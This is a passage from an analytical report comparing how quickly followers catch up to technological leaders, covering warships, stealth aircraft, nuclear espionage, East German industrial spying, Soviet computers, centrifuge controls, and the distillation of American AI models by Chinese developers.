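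Gilli and Gilli test the argument by comparing two rising powers. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made all others obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, resisted bigger ships because of their cost and held up German research on turbines. German shipyards kept drawing obsolete designs until late 1905, although the navy had known of the new concept since 1903. Even so, Germany matched the *Dreadnought* within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, German fire was nearly as accurate as British fire, with 2.3 percent of shells hitting their targets compared with 2.45 percent.

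China had far more help in copying the F-22. Its economy grew by about 3,000 percent between 1991 and 2017, compared with 88 percent for Germany's between 1890 and 1916. Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of stealth fighters, and China bought aircraft and expertise from Russia and Israel. The J-20 still arrived with weak engines, unreliable flight software and small forward wings that reflect radar. Gilli and Gilli reason that if spying and open trade made copying easy, China should have been faster than Germany.

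### Objections to the comparison

Robert Farley, a scholar of military technology, replied in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that the *Dreadnought* was easy to copy. It combined existing technologies, and Japan and the United States had thought of the design earlier but built more slowly. He suggests that a better modern equivalent is guided munitions, which also recombine existing parts and which China seems to have mastered. Gilli and Gilli answered in The Diplomat that turbines and fire-control systems were barely ready for warships in 1906, and that the F-22 also improved on existing technology, including the stealth of the F-117. Their reply shows that the *Dreadnought* and the F-22 are less different than Farley thinks, but comparing two weapons can't separate the effect of complexity from everything else that changed in a century.

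Farley also doubts that the theory covers weapons in general. Many industrial countries can build ballistic and cruise missiles, and governments signed treaties to limit the spread of some weapons because technical difficulty was not enough to stop it. He adds that Gilli and Gilli leave out export controls and say little about the legal arms trade, which may spread know-how better than hacking. Their explanation is therefore most convincing for the narrow class of products that combine huge numbers of precise parts and are of little use unless they equal the best.

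Their comparison also uses absolute lags, even though modern weapons take everyone longer to develop. The F-22 took about 20 years to develop and the J-20 followed 12 years later, so the normalised lag (the lag divided by the leader's development time) is 0.6. The *Dreadnought* took roughly two years from design to completion, which gives Germany a normalised lag of 1.5 to 2.5. If the J-20 still doesn't count as a match, the lag had reached 21 years by the end of 2026, and the normalised lag is at least 1.05. That is still below Germany's, although it will keep rising until China catches up. Much of the slowdown since 1906 may therefore come from longer development times rather than from a loss of the follower's advantage. The same reasoning suggests short lags for AI, where leaders produce new models every few months.

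Gilli and Gilli's claim that copying saved China little time is better supported, since the J-20 also took about 20 years. But they understate the saving in money when they put it at 14 to 20 percent per aircraft. The prices they quote, $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply 16 to 30 percent.

### What the CSET study adds

Westwick's history supports the emphasis on tacit knowledge. Radar-absorbing materials behaved differently depending on temperature, pressure and humidity, and a manager at Lockheed compared them to living things. Lockheed and Northrop put designers and production workers in the same building so that workers could tell designers directly when a part was impossible to make. Kelly Johnson said the Soviets could not have copied Lockheed's earlier SR-71 aircraft even from its blueprints, because they couldn't cut, shape and weld titanium well enough.

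But Westwick also shows that experience can hold a company back. At Lockheed, Johnson and other veterans insisted that aerodynamics should determine an aircraft's shape, which suppressed early work on stealth. The company succeeded only after managers put radar specialists in charge. Northrop gave aerodynamicists more influence and lost the contest for the F-117, but their preference for curved surfaces helped it win the contract for the B-2 bomber, which had to fly much farther than the F-117.

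Lockheed and Northrop also show that a well-prepared rival can finish soon after the leader, as in the space race. The Pentagon kept their teams separate except for a few hints, yet both produced stealth aircraft. Both started with years of research on radar scattering to draw on. Northrop had formed its radar group in the early 1960s, and the Air Force had paid for university research since the 1950s. After that preparation, Lockheed built its first prototype in 20 months and the F-117 in 31.

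### How quickly ordinary products spread

In ordinary industry, information reaches competitors quickly. The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms for a study published in 1985 and found that rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how the result worked within about a year. News of stealth reached the Soviet Union about as fast, so the long delay in copying it must have come from the work that remained after the leak.

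Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured the time from a product's commercial launch to the arrival of competitors. Across 46 major innovations, the average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986. Products became more complex over the same period, so complexity alone does not slow competitors.

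The two studies can be reconciled with Gilli and Gilli because competitors in a market don't have to equal the leader. People will buy a slightly worse refrigerator if it is cheaper, but a fighter jet that is slightly worse than its opponent may lose every fight. Commercial followers can usually also buy machines and parts from the leader's suppliers. AI models resemble ordinary products in that an open-weight model can attract millions of users without being the best. However, the open-weight lag is a stricter measure than commercial success, since it ends only when an open-weight model matches the closed one.

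### What makes copying fast or slow

The cases point to five features that affect the speed of copying.

A stolen copy of a program is already the finished product, so the thief doesn't have to manufacture anything. Someone who steals the plans for a fighter jet still needs a factory to build it.

Published methods save followers from repeating research. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to trace how ideas spread between companies, and finds a typical lag of 3.3 years for published science and 4.8 years for technology at the same companies. But publication doesn't guarantee rapid copying, as the history of Ufimtsev's theory shows.

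A larger number of capable rivals shortens the wait for the fastest one. Suppose that each of n rivals would need m months on average and has the same chance of succeeding in every month, independently of the others. Then

average time until the first success ≈ m/n

If each rival takes an average of 24 months to copy a technology, the fastest of six takes about four months on average. This calculation exaggerates the effect of adding rivals, because real rivals learn from one another and need some minimum time to do the work. But it helps explain why a weapon with one or two serious imitators spreads more slowly than a product with dozens.

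Physical tooling slows followers because they may have to build the tools before the product, as the Soviet propeller-makers would have had to do.

The last feature is how much a finished product reveals. A photograph of an F-22 shows its outline, which the J-20's resembles, but not its coatings, engine alloys or software.

### A trained model, the skill of training it and the chips it needs

In AI, trained models, the skill of training them and the chips fall at different points on this scale because they differ on almost every feature.

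| Feature | Trained model | Skill of training | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital copying | exact and almost free | code and data, but not judgement | design files only |
| Published methods | free software for running it | many, though leaders now withhold more | general principles, but few production details |
| Capable rivals | anyone with enough hardware | several companies near the frontier | very few, and one maker of EUV machines |
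| Physical tooling | computers that users can rent | thousands of chips for months | some of the most precise machines in industry |
| What the product reveals | its behaviour, and its weights if published | little about how developers trained it | its circuits, but not how to manufacture them |

Gilli and Gilli's argument hardly applies to copying a trained model, because someone who downloads the weights gets the original's full performance without understanding how it works. The equivalent would be duplicating an F-22 with its engines, coatings and software intact. To match a closed model, though, a rival usually has to train its own. It can also learn from the closed model's answers, which reveal more about the model than photographs reveal about a fighter.

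The skill of training AI models is partly tacit, but followers seem to acquire it in months or a few years. Ben Cottier's study of GPT-3 found that money could make up for some inexperience. People build tacit knowledge by trying things, so they learn faster when each attempt is short. The GPT-3 project took about three months, whereas an aircraft programme can last 20 years. Developers can also test a new model on public benchmarks within days and see how far behind they are. By contrast, Gilli and Gilli quote a source who said in 2018 that Chinese engineers still could not find the main cause of their engine's faults. The skill could become harder to copy if training methods grow more complex and leaders publish less.

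Chips are the part of AI that is slow to copy. Westwick lists AI among the technologies that depend less on precision manufacturing, which is true of models but not of chips. A country that had to make its own frontier chips from scratch would face a lag of decades. Most AI developers avoid this by buying or renting chips. American export controls are meant to deny Chinese developers that option.

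A developer needs both the chips and the skill before it can train a model. If it can acquire them at the same time, then

matching time = max(time to get chips, time to acquire the skill) + time to train

A hypothetical company that already has the skill and needs four months for training would match the leader in four months if it had the chips, but in 28 months if it had to wait two years for them. Getting chips sooner would not help a company that still lacks the skill. The historical cases therefore imply a short lag for developers who can get enough chips and a much longer one for those who can't, and an average of the two would be a poor forecast for either group.

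Two forecasts made before GPT-3 identified most of these considerations. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, expected AI to spread quickly if commercial research drove it, much as steel and chemicals had in the late nineteenth century. He expected it to spread more slowly for purely military uses, or if only the richest companies and countries could afford the computing. Gilli and Gilli predicted in 2019 that adding AI and autonomy would make weapons even harder to imitate. The predictions are compatible because they concern different tasks. An air force might download an open-weight model in a day but still need many years to build it into a reliable fighter.

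## How much time espionage and distillation save

A follower who copies from the leader usually catches up sooner. The saving is the difference between two lags:

time saved = lag without copying − lag with copying

Historians and analysts can observe how far a follower lagged when it used espionage or distillation, but they have to estimate how far it would have lagged otherwise. To do that, they must decide what the follower would have done instead. A spy who delivers a document a month before its publication saves a month at most, and engineers who can't copy a rival's method may soon find another that works.

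The lags in the earlier sections already reflect copying. Soviet spies passed on American bomb designs during the 49 months between the two countries' first tests, and many developers of open-weight models train them partly on the answers of closed ones. Forecasters can therefore compare the historical lags with the open-weight lag directly. To estimate how much the lag would grow if the leaders stopped the copying, they need to know how much time it saves. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask the related question of what would happen if American companies slowed down. They divide the abilities of Chinese models into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through distillation, espionage and smuggled chips.

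### What spies gave the Soviet bomb project

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, and Ted Hall, the youngest physicist on the Manhattan Project, each gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium implosion bomb. In this design, chemical explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it can sustain a chain reaction. Squeezing helps because the amount of material needed falls with the square of its density:

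critical mass ∝ 1 / density²

Doubling the density cuts the plutonium needed to a quarter.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* lists what else the spies passed on. Fuchs and Hall reported on ways of separating uranium, Russell McNutt supplied plans of the uranium factory at Oak Ridge, Alan Nunn May described a Canadian reactor, and David Greenglass handed over part of a bomb's triggering mechanism. In all, fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees passed on about 10,000 pages. British and American intelligence identified Fuchs only in 1949, long after he had delivered the design.

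Stalin decided to follow the American route as closely as possible because he thought it was the fastest and most reliable. His scientists still checked the stolen data laboriously, because they worried that the FBI might have planted false information and the project's leaders had reason to expect execution if the first test failed. Two independent copies of the same design were therefore much more useful to them than one.

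Some of the most useful information was public. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, its official account of the Manhattan Project. Soviet managers used it as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for thousands of engineers. General Groves allowed its release because he thought the advanced technical secrets mattered most. His critics thought a rival would save more time from the general outline, and Gordin judges that they were mostly right.

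The spies could not supply uranium ore, reactors or factories. Nunn May's sample of uranium-235 weighed 162 micrograms, and a bomb needs kilograms. But information made the shortage less serious. The Soviet Union's poor ore was good enough for making plutonium, while separating enough uranium-235 for a simpler bomb would have been slower and more expensive.

### From no time saved to three years

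The usual estimate is that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The historian David Holloway, quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, thought the country could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which is 16 to 40 months after the actual test in August 1949. The lag behind the United States would then have been 65 to 89 months instead of 49, so on Holloway's estimate espionage cut it by 25 to 45 percent.

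Gordin doubts that the spies saved any time, because checking their reports took so much work. The essay replies that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, which seems right. However, it concedes that Holloway's dates are a judgement, not the result of modelling the project.

The disagreement is easier to understand if the project is divided into two tasks that ran side by side, designing the bomb and producing the plutonium. The slower task sets the date. Suppose that the design would take 40 months without spies and 12 months with them, and that the plutonium takes 36 months either way. Then

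time saved = max(40, 36) − max(12, 36) = 4 months

The spies in this invented example save 28 months of design work but bring the bomb forward by only four months. Uranium delayed the real project more than anything else, so Gordin's low estimate is plausible even if the stolen design was excellent. Holloway's higher estimate is right only if the design would have been the slower task, or if the stolen information also sped up plutonium production.

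Gordin accepts that the spies removed a great deal of uncertainty. A team with an untested design may succeed at once or lose years to a mistake, whereas a team copying a bomb that has already worked has a narrower range of possible completion dates. Espionage can therefore make a lag more predictable even when it doesn't shorten it much on average.

### East Germany's industrial spies

The bomb is a single case, so nobody can compare it with an otherwise identical project that had no spies. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) compares many cases, using a database kept by the Stasi, East Germany's secret service. The database holds records of the information that East German informants in the West sent home between 1970 and 1989.

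Glitz and Meyersson linked the information to individual industries and measured each industry's total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital. They tested whether the productivity gap with West Germany narrowed more in industries that received more information. Comparing industries helps rule out events that affected the whole East German economy, such as a change in oil prices. According to BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage*, the results were similar when they used output per worker instead.

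Espionage significantly narrowed the productivity gap between East and West Germany, according to a study described by ITIF (2022), an American think tank. An increase of one standard deviation in the flow of information reduced an industry's gap by 7.3 percentage points. Without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. An earlier version of the study put this figure at 10.3 percent, so the size of the effect depends on the method. Citing that earlier version, ITIF (2020) reports that espionage raised productivity in electronics by 41 percent, and that overall West German productivity was still 3.6 times as high as East German. Without espionage, it would have been about 4.2 times as high, using the 13.3 percent estimate.

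The study does not measure lags, but its estimate can be roughly converted into years. Making up a 13.3 percent loss in productivity takes growth of about 15 percent, or about seven years at 2 percent a year. Two decades of spying therefore gave East Germany the equivalent of perhaps seven years of ordinary growth, though it remained far behind.

A few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the benefit, and the effect was largest in industries that were already close to the West German level. Both results fit Gilli and Gilli's argument that a follower needs its own skills and equipment before it can use what it learns. The study also provides some evidence that stolen technology displaced East Germany's own research, which would have made the long-run benefit smaller than the immediate one.

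One weakness of the method is that the Stasi chose which industries to spy on. The method would understate the spies' contribution if they concentrated on industries in trouble, and overstate it if they concentrated on industries in which the government was also investing heavily, because some of the gains would have come from the investment.

The best evidence on the larger Soviet programme comes from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell. In 1981 and 1982 he gave France about 4,000 secret documents, and France shared the information with the United States. The documents showed that a commission in Moscow collected requests for Western technology from weapons designers and passed them to the spy agencies. They are good evidence of what the designers wanted and received, but weaker evidence of how long the same work would have taken without espionage.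 Gus Weiss, a White House official, later described how the United States used the lists of requests to plant flawed chips and turbine designs. Such sabotage makes copying harder, because a follower who knows that some plans are wrong has to test all of them.

### Stealing weights and stealing methods

An AI developer can copy from a rival by stealing a model's weights, stealing the methods used to build it, or distilling it, which means training another model on its answers.

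Theft of weights could save the most time, since the thief gets the finished model. The best-known leak, of Meta's LLaMA in 2023, involved a model that the company was already sharing with approved researchers, so it is weak evidence of how easily a rival could steal closely guarded weights. A theft also might not shorten the open-weight lag, because a government or company with a stolen frontier model has good reasons to keep it secret. The thief could still use the model to produce training data for an open-weight one, without filters or account bans to limit this.

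At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a stolen model also falls 7 points behind in six months unless the thief can improve it.

Stolen methods are harder to turn into a model. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing more than 500 files about the company's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Such files could help a rival build a data centre, but it would still have to buy or make the chips and then train its own model.

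Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) explains why a follower that copies a leader's methods still lags behind. Even if the follower understood a new model's methods on the day of its release, it would need to start a new training run. If that takes three months, the leader has three more months to advance. In practice, the follower also has to find out which ideas matter. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply look this up.

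Developers do much of this copying without theft. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less training compute. Knowing that something works encourages other developers to try it, as happened with GPT-3. Spies can shorten the lag only by the time outsiders would have needed to work out the same ideas.

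*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that the value of stolen methods depends on what drives progress in AI. If the leader owes its lead to a few simple insights, a spy could pass them on in a page, but stolen ideas save little time if the lead comes mostly from having more chips. Most leads probably have both causes, so theft is likely to save the most time just after a breakthrough.

### How distillation works

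To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, selects good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The stronger model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student. In the original technique, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible answer. Companies that sell access to closed models do not reveal these probabilities, so followers work with the text alone.

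*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American national security think tank CNAS, distinguishes four uses of the teacher model: writing new training material, revealing the reasoning steps behind its answers, removing errors from existing data, and grading the student model's attempts at a problem. American companies usually hide their models' reasoning steps, but users can sometimes trick a model into revealing them.

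Distillation can be useful even with little data. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and trained one of Alibaba's models on them. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. East Germany may also have stifled its own research and become dependent on others in this way.

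A distilled model seldom gains all the abilities of the original. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent.

### Accusations and replies

In 2026 Anthropic accused four Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. The table shows the number of exchanges (a question and its answer) reported in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a study by the think tank SCSP. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, assumes that an exchange contains 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. The last column applies this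 range to each company's exchanges.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 290–720 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion |

Anthropic made these counts from what it detected, and it competes with the companies it accuses. If the counts are right, three of the four companies collected enough to matter. Lambert's institute used about 20 billion tokens of example answers for its Olmo 3 model, and Epoch AI calculates that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1.

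CNAS compares the total for MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek with the 6.4 billion tokens of example answers that DeepSeek used to train R1, and concludes that even a third of the total would be orders of magnitude larger. By Lambert's estimate, however, a third would be roughly 8 to 21 times as large. The companies also took unequal shares. DeepSeek's exchanges contained fewer tokens than R1's training examples, and Lambert expects them to have had a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

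In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named the same four companies, plus StepFun and Z.ai, and said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work. The companies hid their locations by buying access through resellers known as transfer stations. The agencies said distillation made development significantly faster, but they did not estimate how many months it saved.

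Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and GPT-5 came out that August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek may have used these models for later updates, but they can't explain the success of the original R1. The agencies also count gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's teachers, but anyone can download that open-weight model, so their list mixes unauthorised copying with ordinary use of published models.

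In a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne two months later, a US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of the three sources was in a neutral position or gave a measurement of distillation's effect.

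Chinese officials had already answered the charge in private talks in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no commitments. China's public response had been sharper in April, when its embassy called similar White House accusations "pure slander", as PC Gamer reported. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. Distillation is legal and common in other countries, including the United States, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

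### Does distillation explain the short lag?

CNAS notes that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, and reasons that capable companies would not go to such trouble for nothing. But this shows only that distillation is worth its low price, since a company can find a cheap source of data useful without depending on it.

The timing fits poorly with the official claim that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have been catching up. By SCSP's approximate readings of Epoch's index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore happened before or near the start of the campaigns that the US agencies describe, and the gap grew while those campaigns continued. Earlier distillation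 may have gone undetected, though, and other things changed too, including the supply of chips.

Comparing companies gives a similar result. Alibaba had more than eight times as many recorded exchanges with Claude as Moonshot, but its Qwen4-Max scored well below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on Alibaba's own chart of command-line skills. The comparison is crude because Anthropic's counts cover different periods for the two companies and exclude distillation from other models.

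Hacking offers another test, because Anthropic blocks requests for help with it, which leaves followers less to copy. If distillation were essential, open-weight models should be much further behind in hacking than in other skills. Kimi K3 was, but GLM-5.2 was not. This test can't settle the question either, because distilled programming data may also help a model to hack.

The most important technical objection concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. A developer at the AI company Zyphra, which also distils other companies' models, argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that this stage produces the largest gains in ability. The student model has to learn from its own attempts, because another model's answers don't show which of its own habits work. Distilled answers mostly give it a better starting point.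 DeepSeek showed that even this is optional by training an early version of R1 with reinforcement learning alone, although the result was less efficient and somewhat erratic.

CNAS's list of uses weakens the objection, because a strong teacher can grade the student's attempts. Grading matters most for tasks that a simple program can't check, such as rewriting a large body of code. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude for grading. Lambert thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have relied on Claude during live training, because its access was spread over so many accounts. He also believes Chinese companies have excellent reinforcement learning systems of their own.

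### Why imitation alone does not overtake the leader

A student model that only imitates its teacher has no source of better answers. Its developer also needs access to the teacher before it can start, and then time to collect answers and train the student. By then the leading lab is usually working on its next model. The US agencies say that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. SCSP puts Fable 5 at 163 points on Epoch's index and Kimi K3 at 158, a difference of about four months at the frontier's recent pace.

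A student model can outperform its teacher if its developer adds something. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, probably because Anthropic had trained it on the output of newer versions of Opus. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) disputes the White House's claim that distilled models never match the full performance of the original, and gives GLM-5.1's hacking skills as a counterexample. Followers can therefore lead in particular skills, but to lead overall they would have to outperform their teachers in most skills before the teachers' successors came out.

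Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI guesses that distillation could shrink a tenfold compute disadvantage several-fold, but not eliminate it. The evidence is patchy. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of the reasons. The saving also varies by skill, from several-fold on a science test to more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test.

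### How many months?

Nobody has measured how many months distillation saves. CNAS explains that a proper experiment would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Lambert doubts that the effect of distillation would be easy to detect in the lag.

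Epoch's guess about compute does allow a rough calculation. If distillation cuts the compute needed for a given ability by a factor k, and the leaders' effective compute (the amount of computing adjusted for better methods) grows by a factor g each year, then

months saved = 12 × log k / log g

The table shows the result for two assumed growth rates.

| Compute saved by distillation | Leaders' effective compute grows fivefold a year | Leaders' effective compute grows tenfold a year |
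|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | 4 months |
| 3 times | 8 months | 6 months |
| 5 times | 12 months | 8 months |

If these figures were right, the open-weight lag of four to eight months might roughly double without distillation. They are probably too high, because they are based on the assumption that followers would have no substitute for it. American companies pay experts in science, medicine and finance to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and the Zyphra developer argues that Chinese companies could do the same at home. That would be slower and more expensive, but it would recover part of the loss. Distillation seems more likely to save a few months than a year, and it could save close to nothing for companies with strong research of their own.

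### If the leaders cut off access

American companies are trying to make copying harder, which may eventually provide better evidence of how much time it saves. In the commentary *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) argues that these efforts will force followers to rely more on their own compute, data and methods. He notes that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had fallen to twelfth on the Artificial Analysis index by December 2026. Part of the fall came from a change in the tests, since the same model had been fourth on the previous version. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, but attributes this to chip restrictions as well as the campaign against distillation. If the lag grows, the two causes will be hard to separate.

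The US agencies recommend that companies share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. The second measure resembles the flawed designs that the United States planted after reading the Farewell papers. Altering answers could slow followers even if they detected it, because they would have to check the rest of their data. But it could also spoil the answers given to honest customers whom a company wrongly suspected.

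Keeping the strongest models private would be more effective, but their developers would lose the revenue from selling them. Even then, the open-weight lag would grow only if the fastest publishers lost access. CNAS points out that once one company has distilled an American model and published the result, every other developer can distil the published copy without accessing an American server.

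## What export controls did to the lag

Export controls are meant to slow a follower by stopping it from buying machines, materials or parts. As with espionage, nobody can observe how long the same follower would have taken without them. A follower that can't buy a product also has more reason to make it, so controls can delay its access to a technology even if they lead it to produce its own sooner.

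### The Western embargo and Soviet computers

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on what they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. The committee lasted until 1994. Its members restricted fast computers and, later, chipmaking equipment. They raised the limits as older machines became common.

Soviet engineers built their first computers without Western machines. By the 1960s, Soviet factories were producing many incompatible designs, each with few programs. Late in the decade the government decided to base a common family of computers on IBM's System/360, so that the whole bloc could use the many programs written for it. Sergei Lebedev, the country's leading designer, opposed this. The table shows the lag before and after the decision.

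| Capability | West | Soviet Union | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer that stores its own program | Manchester, 1948 | MESM, 1950 | about 2½ years |
| About a million operations a second | IBM Stretch, 1961 | BESM-6, 1967 | about 6 years |
| System/360 | first deliveries, 1965 | ES-1020, 1972 | about 7 years |
| System/370 | first deliveries, 1971 | second ES series, late 1970s | 6 to 8 years |
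| IBM personal computer | 1981 | ES-1840, 1986 | about 5 years |

The lag more than doubled before the first copy appeared, so the decision to copy IBM can't have caused that increase. Afterwards the lag stayed at five to eight years. Copying may have kept it there, since engineers could begin only once IBM had launched a machine. IBM had already moved on to System/370 when the first System/360 copies left the factory. Even a steady lag meant a large difference in power. If performance doubles every two years, a computer seven years behind is about one-eleventh as powerful.

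The embargo is one possible cause of the growing lag, since computers came to depend on chips and the bloc could not freely buy chipmaking tools. But CoCom was active for almost the whole history of Soviet computing, so there is no earlier period to compare with.

Central planning is the main rival explanation. In Schneider's interview *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the Soviet Union was good at single projects such as Sputnik but bad at spreading new technology through its economy. He cites a 1969 CIA report that reached a similar conclusion. His account of Japan supports this argument. Japan was a member of CoCom rather than a target, and it led in consumer electronics, yet it fell behind the United States in adopting computers because it trained too few software engineers.

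Ding's argument better explains why Soviet offices and factories had few computers than why the best Soviet machines were late. The embargo probably contributed to both the shortage and the delay, because without it Soviet organisations could have bought Western computers within months of their launch. It may have had less effect on how long Soviet industry took to build its own computers, and might even have shortened that time.

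### Centrifuges that small teams could build

A uranium bomb needs uranium with a high concentration of one rare isotope, uranium-235. A gas centrifuge raises the concentration by spinning uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall. Each machine has a small effect, which depends on its speed:

ln(enrichment per machine) ∝ (rotor speed)²

The fastest centrifuge rotors need special steel or carbon fibre, and supplier countries control exports of both. A country without these materials can make slower rotors from aluminium and compensate by building more machines. At half the speed, the gas has to pass through about four times as many machines in a row.

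The United States tried early on to keep centrifuges from spreading. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, American occupation authorities in West Germany refused to let Brazil buy some in 1954, even though these machines would have needed many years to produce enough uranium for a weapon. Some American specialists doubted that such refusals could work. The archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) quotes a report from around 1960 in which Union Carbide, a contractor to the US nuclear programme, concluded that a small secret plant "would not be too difficult to build".

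The nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp later made this argument in detail. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he examined the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and concluded that nearly any state could now build a basic machine without foreign help or controlled materials. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had obtained centrifuges with minimal staff and technical resources. Kemp told MIT News in *3 Questions* that technology was once a barrier but stopped being one during the 1970s and 1980s.

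*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) reproduces a passage from Kemp's paper that shows how much enrichment had changed. The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed 12,000 people at its peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year and ran on a single diesel generator. Kemp put its cost in 2014 at as little as $20 million. The comparison exaggerates the gain from better technology, because the two plants differ in output as well as method.

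Peter Jenkins, a former British diplomat, agreed in LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that Kemp had shown the controls to be porous. The main evidence against Kemp's argument comes from countries that relied on imports. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Outlawing State Sponsored Nuclear Procurement Programs* (2016), illicit purchases played a crucial role in the Iranian and North Korean programmes. Kemp himself had traced part of this trade in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008), which describes how the technology spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and from there to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

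Both sides can be right, because imports may save a country years without being essential. Kemp's evidence concerns what countries can do, but a forecast of the lag also depends on how fast they do it. States that kept risking illegal purchases presumably expected to finish sooner by making them. Kemp also accepts that controls restrict access to faster centrifuges and can make things harder for a badly organised programme, as in Libya and possibly Iraq. This fits Hymans's finding that management largely explains why later bomb projects took so long.

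Political pressure may have delayed the spread of nuclear weapons more than controls on parts did. Miller, in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, finds that since the late 1970s American sanctions have failed to stop programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting them. This success is easy to miss because the deterred states never appear in a list of weapons programmes. Sanctions lengthened the lag by postponing the decision to start a programme, and had little effect on how long the work took.

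One reason controls failed, according to Kemp, is that the technology needed for a nuclear weapon stayed the same while ordinary industry improved. Controls on any fixed capability weaken in this way, and the chips and methods needed to match GPT-3 have likewise become cheap. But the AI frontier keeps moving, so a follower that would eventually reach any given level can still remain behind the leader indefinitely.

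### The supercomputer ban of 2015

In February 2015 the US Commerce Department stopped exports of American chips to four Chinese supercomputing institutions, saying their machines were being used for nuclear weapons work. One of the machines, Tianhe-2, was the fastest in the world, at 33.9 petaflops, or 33.9 million billion calculations a second. It ran on Intel processors, and its owners had planned to add more that year.

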